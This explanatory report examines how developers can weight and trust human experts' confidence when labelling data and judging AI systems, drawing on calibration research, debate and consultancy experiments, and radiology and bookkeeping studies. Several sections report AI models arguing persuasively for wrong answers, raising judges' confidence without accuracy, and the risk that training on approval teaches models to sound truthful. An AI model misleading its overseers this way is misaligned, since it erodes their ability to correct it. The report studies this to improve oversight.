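Weighting labels by confidence could greatly enlarge a wrong majority. Suppose 100 people are asked whether New York or Rome is farther north. Eighty say New York with 80% confidence, and 20 say Rome, the correct answer, with 60% confidence. If all labels count equally, the wrong answer leads by 4 to 1. With log-odds weights, it leads by nearly 14 to 1, so the developer ends up with a wrong label and little reason to check it. A persuasive argument from an AI system might mislead a group of reviewers in much the same way.

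In some expert work, confidence hardly helps in choosing between labels. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, recruited 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals. Each read eight short descriptions of research ideas, sorted them into four tiers of quality and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. A choice of tier counted as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that published the work.

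| | Editors and board members | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 48 | 174 |
| Ratings | 384 | 2,530 |
| Average accuracy (guessing gives 25%) | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Mean confidence when right | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Correlation between confidence and correctness | 0.056 | 0.095 |

The correlation between the editors' confidence and their accuracy could easily be due to chance. The juniors' correlation is probably real, because it is based on far more ratings, but it is too small to be very useful. The editors' familiarity with the topic predicted their accuracy even less well (a correlation of 0.013). A plain majority vote among the editors was right on 41.6% of the 89 ideas for which the vote had a clear winner.

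Journal tier is only a rough measure of an idea's quality. The descriptions left out methods and results, which real editors also judge, so an editor could be right to admire an idea that researchers later tested badly. But confidence can be informative on this task. Gong and colleagues trained language models on publication records and tested them on the same ideas. The models were right 55% to 59% of the time and gave higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

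Weighting experts' labels by their confidence is worse than ignoring confidence when it is unrelated to accuracy. If three independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If one of them always says "99%" without being more accurate, and so decides every case, the group is right only 70% of the time. Weighting by raw confidence could do even more harm in a group like the French physicians who judged headaches, because the most overconfident physicians, whose confidence was also the least informative, would have the most influence.

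### Weighting experts by their record

*Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group decisions, says that weighting votes by reliability is often advisable, and then asks how to assess reliability. Roger Cooke of TU Delft does this with a method he calls the Classical Model. Before the main questions, each expert answers about ten questions from their own field whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each one, the expert gives three values that the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

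The researchers then count how often the truth fell into each of the four regions that these values create. If s is the share in a region and e is the share expected there (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), the test statistic for n questions is

2n Σ s ln(s/e)

The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the truth falls equally often above and below the middle value. If the expert's 90% ranges contain all ten answers, the score is about 0.55. With four misses, two above the range and two below, it is 0.10, and with five it is 0.014. Multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are gives a combined score, which determines the expert's weight. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, say that narrowness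 varies much less between experts than statistical accuracy does, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

At first sight, the record of weighting experts by their performance is impressive. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts, on subjects ranging from food poisoning to melting ice sheets. About three quarters of the experts did so badly on the test questions that a conventional statistical test would reject the hypothesis that they were well calibrated. The researchers set performance weights using 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest, where they beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

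The performance-weighted forecasts did better overall because their ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions, their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equal-weighted forecasts. Perfect calibration would average 0.5. The narrower ranges more than made up for the small loss in statistical accuracy.

Performance weighting reduced errors in point forecasts by only about 12% compared with combining the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights and taking the middle value. This comparison apparently used the same questions to set the performance weights and to test them. Cooke and colleagues report a 65% improvement, but that is over averaging the experts' best guesses. The errors of that average were typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting and 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted distributions.

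In one study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533, but combining their distributions gave a figure close to 200 with either kind of weight.

Critics doubt that ten questions can identify the better experts. Kevin Wilson in 2017, and Robert Winkler and his colleagues in 2018, raised the concern that an expert who did well once might not do well again. An expert might be tired on the day of the test, or the questions might happen to suit one person.

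Cooke and colleagues replied with a test that randomly reassigned each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, to see how much experts would differ by chance. The real panel's average accuracy score exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. They estimate that experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of panels.

This shows that some experts did consistently better than others across the test questions. The cause could still be something that lasted throughout the session but not beyond it, such as tiredness, and the result doesn't show that a short test identifies the right people. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers left out three questions at a time. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to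 100% of the total.

Weighting experts differently also can't do much about a mistake that nearly all of them make. Nane and Cooke analyzed 6,761 forecasts, measuring where the true value fell within each expert's distribution and how much of the variation came from the question and how much from the expert. In the ice sheet study, the question explained 55% of the variation and the expert less than 2%. The experts' errors were clearly not independent, since on one question the true value lay at or above the 95th percentile for 18 of the 20 experts.

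Weighting experts' labels by calibration can favour the less accurate expert. Nane and Cooke invent two rain forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains 1% of the time after every forecast below 50% and 99% of the time after every forecast above it. The second has far worse calibration but a much better Brier score (0.18 against 0.34, on Brier's original scale). If both had to say "rain" or "no rain", the first would be right 75% of the time and the second 99%. It makes more sense for a developer to recalibrate both forecasters and weight them by how well their forecasts separate rain from no rain. Cooke's experts gave ranges for quantities, so his results don't show how well performance weights work for yes-or-no labels.

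### Estimating accuracy without known answers

When nobody knows the right answers, the pattern of agreement between labellers can still reveal who is accurate. Suppose three people label yes-or-no items independently and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. The first two will agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first labeller,

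√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation recovers the other two. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version in 1979 that allows each labeller different error rates for each true answer. The method also has to assume that the labellers are, on the whole, better than chance, since three people who were always wrong would agree just as often as three who were always right.

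The formula gives wrong accuracies when labellers share errors. Suppose the first labeller is right 90% of the time, and the other two are right 70% of the time but always give the same answer. The formula estimates that the identical pair are right 100% of the time and the best labeller 66%. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, also assume independent errors to check an AI system's calibration without known answers. They warn that collecting more items does not in general remove the bias caused by labellers' errors, and that a majority vote may not either.

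The probabilities these methods produce need checking too. Singer and colleagues examined 39 sets of human labels and found that the winning answer's share of the vote usually understated the probability that it was right, while the Dawid–Skene method usually overstated it. The first result follows from the formula. If ten independent people are each right 70% of the time and split 7 to 3, the majority's answer has a 97% chance of being right, but its share of the vote is only 70%. Shared errors are a likely reason for the second result, because the method treats every agreeing vote as independent evidence.

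Recalibrating the vote shares with temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error across the 39 sets only a little, from 12.0 to 10.6 points. The error fell to 8.5 points when the researchers first averaged the vote shares with the Dawid–Skene probabilities, because their opposite errors partly cancelled out.

### Ignorance and questions with no single answer

So far every item has had one right answer that some experts missed. But if seven out of ten readers think a sentence is offensive and three don't, there may be no fact that the three have overlooked. A soft label records this split as probabilities, 70% "offensive" and 30% "not offensive", instead of keeping only the majority's answer. Its purpose depends on why people disagree.

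Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that a developer who ignores real ambiguity can make a model's calibration worse. They created artificial data in which one group of items had a true split of 70% to 30%, then recalibrated a model using majority labels. Its calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the true split, because the model had learned to be nearly certain about items on which people differ.

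Using the full distribution of people's answers as the target fixed most of this. On four sets of images and sentences, it cut the calibration error by 55% to 87% compared with standard temperature scaling. With one of the methods, a single randomly chosen person's answer per item worked as well as the full distribution, because the randomness averages out over many items. A developer with a small budget could therefore collect one label per item for many items instead of ten per item for a few.

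Tao and colleagues also apply this to skin lesions, where the argument is weaker. Dermatologists may disagree about a photograph, but a biopsy can usually settle whether the lesion is cancerous. If seven out of ten say it is, the chance of cancer can differ from 70%. The voting formula puts it at 97% for independent experts who are each right 70% of the time, but it would be lower if they tend to make the same mistakes. A model that learned to output 70% would be copying the dermatologists' uncertainty instead of estimating the patient's risk. The two medical data sets also used simulated disagreement, so they don't show how real dermatologists' labels would perform.

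When there is a right answer, a better approach is to correct for the experts' errors. Suppose a dermatologist says "cancer" for 90% of cancerous lesions and 20% of harmless ones, and calls 34% of a large batch cancerous. The true share is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 20%. This correction does not identify which lesions are cancerous. Hanada and Futami use this kind of correction for groups of items to which an AI system has given similar probabilities.

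Experts can also express doubt about an item without stating a number. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 people images of digits and had them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. They chose this format partly because people are poor at giving numerical estimates. If "unsure" had half the weight of "yes", someone who answered "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 gave two thirds of their label to 4 and one third to 9. If it had full weight, the label was split equally.

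The two sets of images illustrate both kinds of disagreement. In one, people had written the digits by hand, so the right answer for each image was the digit the writer meant. In the other, a computer had blended two different digits, so the images often had no definite right answer. The labellers were unanimous on 60% of the handwritten images and 19% of the blended ones.

Collecting new labels also changed the most popular answer for about 3% of the handwritten images and a third of the blended ones. Pavlovic and colleagues trained additional models on the new majority labels to separate the benefit of soft labels from the benefit of correcting mistakes. Earlier studies had not separated the two in this way. Soft labels still improved accuracy somewhat, but their main advantage was better calibration on difficult images. The exact weight given to "unsure" answers mattered little in the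 comparisons against the original labels, where accuracy with half and full weight always differed by less than 2 points.

A developer therefore needs to know why an expert is unsure, and a single confidence rating can't show this. "60% sure" may mean "I can't tell what this is" or "I know what this is, and it falls between two categories." The first is a reason to count the label for less and ask someone better informed, while the second is a reason to keep the expert's doubt in the label. It might help to ask experts two separate questions: how sure they are, and how many of their colleagues would agree. Giving experts more information might also help, since disagreement that comes from ignorance should then shrink.

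The editors who judged research ideas probably had both kinds of doubt. Their agreement on the exact tier was close to chance (0.047 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they agreed moderately on which ideas were better than others (0.307 on a similar scale). They seem to have shared a rough sense of quality but drawn the boundaries between tiers in different places. An editor with stricter standards than the journals would often be marked wrong even if they judged ideas well, and weighting labels by confidence would not correct that.

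## Whether experts' confidence can be trusted when they judge AI systems

Weighting labels works best when the developer already knows some of the answers, but experts matter most when no answers are known. A developer who could look up whether an AI system's proof or treatment plan was right would not need to pay a mathematician or physician to judge it. When the answer can't be looked up, the experts give a verdict and a probability but never find out whether they were right.

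The developer can measure experts' calibration on items with checkable answers and assume it holds for the others. The hard-easy effect makes this risky, because checkable items are often easier. Even the St. Louis forecasters' calibration did not carry over from one rain question to another.

Unlike a chest scan, a language model can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and those reasons may make a judge more confident but no more accurate.

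### Debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate relies on the idea that a lie is harder to defend than to refute when a well-informed opponent is present.

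Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system or person argues alone for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so consultancy is a deliberately harsh version of relying on a single AI assistant. In both kinds of experiment, the researchers know the right answers but the judges can't look them up, so the researchers can measure calibration on questions that the judges can't check.

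In an early study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read. The debaters and consultants had read the stories and could quote short passages. The 19 participants all worked for New York University and served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, six belonged to the research team and one was a master's student. The judges stated probabilities, and a leaderboard ranked them by a logarithmic score with a small penalty for each extra round.

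| Who argued | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Judges were best calibrated after debates between people. Small samples inflate expected calibration error, but not by enough to explain the difference. If judges had been perfectly calibrated, with their confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100%, their error would have been about 0.06 over 154 sessions and 0.07 over 96. A greater worry is that the researchers added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time.

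In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they stated confidence of 90% or more. Those who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right 88% of the time. Faulty questions may explain some of that gap, since the researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would have matched the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. Below 90%, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

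These judges also saw the right answer after every session. Michael and colleagues point out that people judging a real AI system may not get such feedback, so their calibration could be worse.

### Judges who already had an opinion

People often have views before an AI system starts arguing. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical of them. They judged claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The language model GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates and one side in 448 consultancies, and the judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each.

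The last column of the table gives the Brier score that the judges would have earned by stating their average accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Debate improved the Brier score by 0.041, with about 0.023 coming from higher accuracy and 0.018 from better use of confidence. Even so, the judges would have scored better if they had stated 70% confidence in every verdict. Consultancy made the score worse, almost entirely because of how judges used confidence, since accuracy hardly changed. After both procedures, judges were still overconfident when they gave ratings above 80%.

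The judges' confidence ratings may not be true probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 100, some judges gave 40 or less to their own answer on a true-or-false claim, when even a pure guess has a 50% chance of being right. Giving fewer such ratings afterwards would improve their Brier scores without any improvement in their judgment. This could explain part of the gain from debate, but not the loss from consultancy.

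A single AI adviser often talked judges out of the right answer. In 140 consultancies where the judge started with the right answer and GPT-4o argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49% of the time. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong at both the start and the end, consultancy raised confidence by 20 points and debate raised it by 10.

All the debates came after the consultancies, which complicates the comparison. For the debates, the researchers kept 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had nearly the same Brier score before the debates as the full group did before the consultancies, so they do not seem to have started out better calibrated. But they had already practised questioning an AI system, which may have helped.

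### When high confidence is informative

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The participants, again recruited through Prolific, were not experts in the ten scientific and technological topics, which included supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier mistakes.

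In the consultancy experiment, the mean confidence of 80 people rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. In the basic debate experiment, the mean confidence of 92 people rose from 58 to 68, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final accuracy was not clearly above 50%, so its gain is less impressive than it looks.

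People's confidence after a debate helped identify the more accurate judgments. Carro and colleagues pooled people who had judged a debate alone with people who were about to discuss one in a group. Overall, 61% of their judgments were right. Judgments with a confidence rating of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with about 56% for the rest. Only about 60 judgments (27.6%) reached that rating, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 84%. If the ratings are read as probabilities, the most confident people were still overconfident by at least 10 percentage points.

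Discussion made some judges more confident without making them more accurate. Among the people who discussed the debate in small groups, 50 had started with a false belief about the general topic. Their mean confidence rose from 63 to 68 after the discussion, while their accuracy stayed at 48%. Developers who ask reviewers to talk before rating their confidence may therefore get higher confidence ratings without getting more accurate labels.

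No specialist checked the true and false statements, which the researchers wrote from sources they considered reliable. All three studies were designed so that the judges lacked some of the knowledge they needed. The results therefore show how arguments affect people who can't check the facts, but not how a radiologist would react to an AI system's opinion on a mammogram.

### Clinicians who see an AI system's answer

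*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), a study in Romania, comes closer to professional work, although its readers were still in training. Ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging read 112 mammography examinations. They graded each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. At least four weeks later they read the same images again, this time with the output of a commercial AI system and a reminder of their own first ratings.

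The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. They changed at least one of the two in 24.3%, so in about 15% of readings they changed only their confidence. Their confidence rose more often than it fell.

Experts can be justified in becoming more confident when an AI system agrees with them. Suppose a radiologist is 70% sure that a scan shows a tumour, and an AI system that is right 80% of the time also reports one. If their errors are independent, the odds of a tumour become 0.7/0.3 × 0.8/0.2, or about 9.3 to 1, so the radiologist should be 90% sure. But if the radiologist and the system tend to misread the same images, their agreement is weaker evidence and 90% is too high. Counting how often confidence changed can't distinguish these cases.

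The study also can't show how much of the change was due to AI, because no residents reread the images without it, and anyone who looks at a difficult scan again after a month may notice something new. The residents raised the category more often than they lowered it when the system reported medium or high suspicion, which suggests that its output had some influence. However, those images may have looked more suspicious on a second look even without AI.

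The residents' judgments seem to have improved. Two experienced breast radiologists had agreed on a category for every breast. On their first reading, the residents recognized 72.0% of the cases these experts considered suspicious, and on their second they recognized 82.3%. The experts' categories were not confirmed by biopsy, so the improvement is in agreement with the experts and may not mean that the residents found more cancers.

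### Reviewers who only look confident

Many people who check AI systems at work never state a probability. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, tried to infer confidence from behaviour instead. They used real work records from 483 bookkeepers, who completed 541,621 reviews of an AI system's classification of financial transactions over six months. The study comes from Docyt, a company that works in AI-assisted accounting.

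The researchers scored each reviewer separately for each client business, giving higher scores to those who worked quickly but not hastily, rarely reversed their own decisions and behaved consistently. They counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it. This is a weak test, because a wrong correction that nobody notices also counts as right.

Decisive behaviour, as measured by the behavioural score, did not identify the better reviewers. Among reviewers who seldom reversed themselves, the researchers compared a group whose corrections usually survived with a group whose corrections usually did not, which they call overconfident. On average, 99.2% of the first group's corrections survived and 5.2% of the overconfident group's, yet the overconfident group had the higher behavioural score (76.2 against 70.1). The gap in survival is not itself a finding, because the researchers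 used survival to define the groups.

The overconfident group may also be less alarming than it sounds. Corrections survived at least 98.5% of the time for both new and long-serving reviewers. If that figure covers the same corrections, the overconfident group must have made less than 2% of them, or fewer than five for each reviewer and client, which is too few to give a reliable survival rate. The study is good evidence against treating speed and decisiveness as signs of expertise, but it doesn't measure calibration, because no bookkeeper said how sure they were.

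### A weight, or a reason to ask someone else

Developers can use experts' stated confidence to weight conflicting labels or to decide which items need a second expert. Weighting requires a given confidence level to mean the same thing for every expert. Choosing items for a second expert can work even if the first expert's numbers are all too high, as long as that expert is generally less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

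Suppose a radiologist labels 1,000 scans. On 700 of them, the radiologist is 95% sure and right 85% of the time. On the other 300, the radiologist is 70% sure and right 60% of the time. In total, 225 labels are wrong. The developer can afford to have a second radiologist relabel 300 scans, and the second radiologist is right 80% of the time whichever scans are chosen.

| Scans sent to the second radiologist | Mistakes left |
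|---|---|
| None | 225 |
| 300 chosen at random | about 218 |
| The 300 with the lower confidence | 165 |

The first radiologist is overconfident by 10 points throughout, but this does no harm because the developer uses only the order of the ratings. However, 105 of the remaining mistakes are on scans where the radiologist was 95% sure, and routing will never catch those. The developer should also have someone else check a random sample of the confident labels. A sample of 100 would estimate their accuracy to within about 7 points, if the second check is reliable.

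Carro and colleagues' study provides weak evidence for weighting votes by confidence. The researchers took people who had judged the same debate, arranged them into 72 groups of three after the fact, and counted their votes in two ways. A plain majority was right in 45 groups (62.5%) and a vote weighted by raw confidence in 47 (65.3%). The weighted vote had also been two groups ahead before the debate.

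Their results for the most confident judgments suggest how well confidence ratings could determine which judgments need a second reviewer. If a developer accepted every judgment rated 85 or more and sent the rest to a second person, that person would have to review nearly three quarters of all judgments, and a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong. Lowering the threshold to 75 would accept more judgments with almost the same accuracy, 74%. This would usefully reduce review work for low-stakes labels, but it would not be a safe way to approve medical advice.

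Routing can also rely on the AI system's uncertainty instead of the expert's. Sinha and Pandey trained a second model to predict whether a bookkeeper would accept the AI system's answer, then tested a rule under which people would review only the 20% of transactions where acceptance looked least likely. Reviewers had corrected 92.5% of those transactions. But the rule would have missed 29.1% of all corrections, which means reviewers had corrected about one in ten of the transactions it would have accepted automatically. Ranking transactions by the AI system's own confidence would have missed 36.3% of corrections.

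Sending judgments for a second opinion when confidence is low doesn't catch a mistake that both the expert and the AI system are sure about. An expert's confidence is also a poor guide after a persuasive argument. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy raised judges' confidence by 16 points on average without making them more accurate, so a fixed confidence threshold would have sent fewer of their judgments for a second opinion when they still needed one.

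### Recording confidence before the AI system answers

Asking experts for a verdict and a confidence rating before they see the AI system's answer avoids some of these problems. Their first answers show what they thought on their own, and any change afterwards shows how far the system moved them. A developer can then have someone else review cases where an expert gave up a confident answer or became much surer without new evidence.

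Recording an expert's confidence before they see an AI system's output prevents the developer from counting that output twice. For example, a radiologist who is 70% sure of a tumour should be 90% sure after learning that the AI system also detected one. If the developer records only the 90% and combines it with the AI system's output as though the two were independent, the result is 97%, which is too high. If the developer has the original 70%, they can combine it with the output once and get 90%.

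Double counting is especially harmful when the labels go back into training. In the accounting system, bookkeepers confirm or correct the AI system's answer, and the results help train the next version. They confirmed it 71% of the time. Some of those confirmations may come from bookkeepers who would have entered something else on a blank form but found the suggested answer good enough. The next version would then be trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if people had independently approved them.

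Recording a first answer has a drawback, because people may stick to it, as the weather forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle perhaps did. The Romanian residents could see their first ratings when they read the images again, and some might have learned more from the AI system if they had not recorded a rating first.

A developer can measure how an AI system's answers affect experts by dividing cases at random into two sets. In the first set, experts would answer every case alone and then read it again, with the system's answer shown for a random half of the cases. The difference between the halves on the second reading would show what the system added. In the second set, experts would see the system's answer from the start. Comparing the two sets would show whether writing down a first answer makes experts too slow to change their minds.

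### Carrying calibration over to answers nobody can check

None of these precautions shows how often experts who say they are "90% sure" are right on items without a known answer. Recalibration assumes that the same stated confidence corresponds to the same accuracy as on the checkable items, and the debate experiments give a specific reason to doubt this. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong one, but only 60% of the time when a person did. The questions were of the same kind, so a developer who had tested the judges only against GPT-4 would have greatly overestimated their accuracy against people.

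Training can make this problem worse. Michael and colleagues note that if people can't tell true answers from false ones, training a model on their approval teaches it to sound truthful. Judges' mistakes can be found and corrected before they affect the model only when the answers can be checked, so the wrong answers that remain after training on uncheckable items are likely to be ones people find convincing. An expert's record on checkable items would then overstate how well they judge uncheckable ones.

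Debate may work better than consultancy when the arguers are more skilful. When people replaced GPT-4 in that study, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. But either change, taken alone, could be due to chance, and GPT-4 differed from the people in more than skill. For example, it was poor at finding useful quotations.

A developer can at least test whether an expert's calibration holds as the items get harder. Suppose the expert's "90%" answers are right 88% of the time on the easiest third of the checkable items, 80% on the middle third and 71% on the hardest. If the uncheckable items are harder still, the overall average of about 80% is probably too high for them, though the developer can't tell from the trend what the right figure is. If accuracy at "90%" is the same in all three groups, the developer has somewhat better grounds for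 applying it to the uncheckable items.

Some answers can be checked, but only with a lot of work. Suppose experts judge 2,000 AI-written analyses, spending the usual ten minutes on each. A developer could choose 100 of them at random and have a team spend a day checking each one. If the experts' quick verdicts were right on 80 of the 100, they would probably be right on about 72% to 88% of all 2,000. The sample has to be random because the analyses that are easiest to check are likely to be the ones that experts already judge well.

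When there is no way to check experts' answers, disagreement between them can still reveal overconfidence. Suppose two experts independently answer the same yes-or-no questions, each with an average confidence of 95%, and they disagree on 20% of them. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%, and they are overconfident by at least 5 points on average. Agreement does not prove that they are well calibrated, because two experts who have read the same persuasive argument from an AI system may agree and both be wrong.
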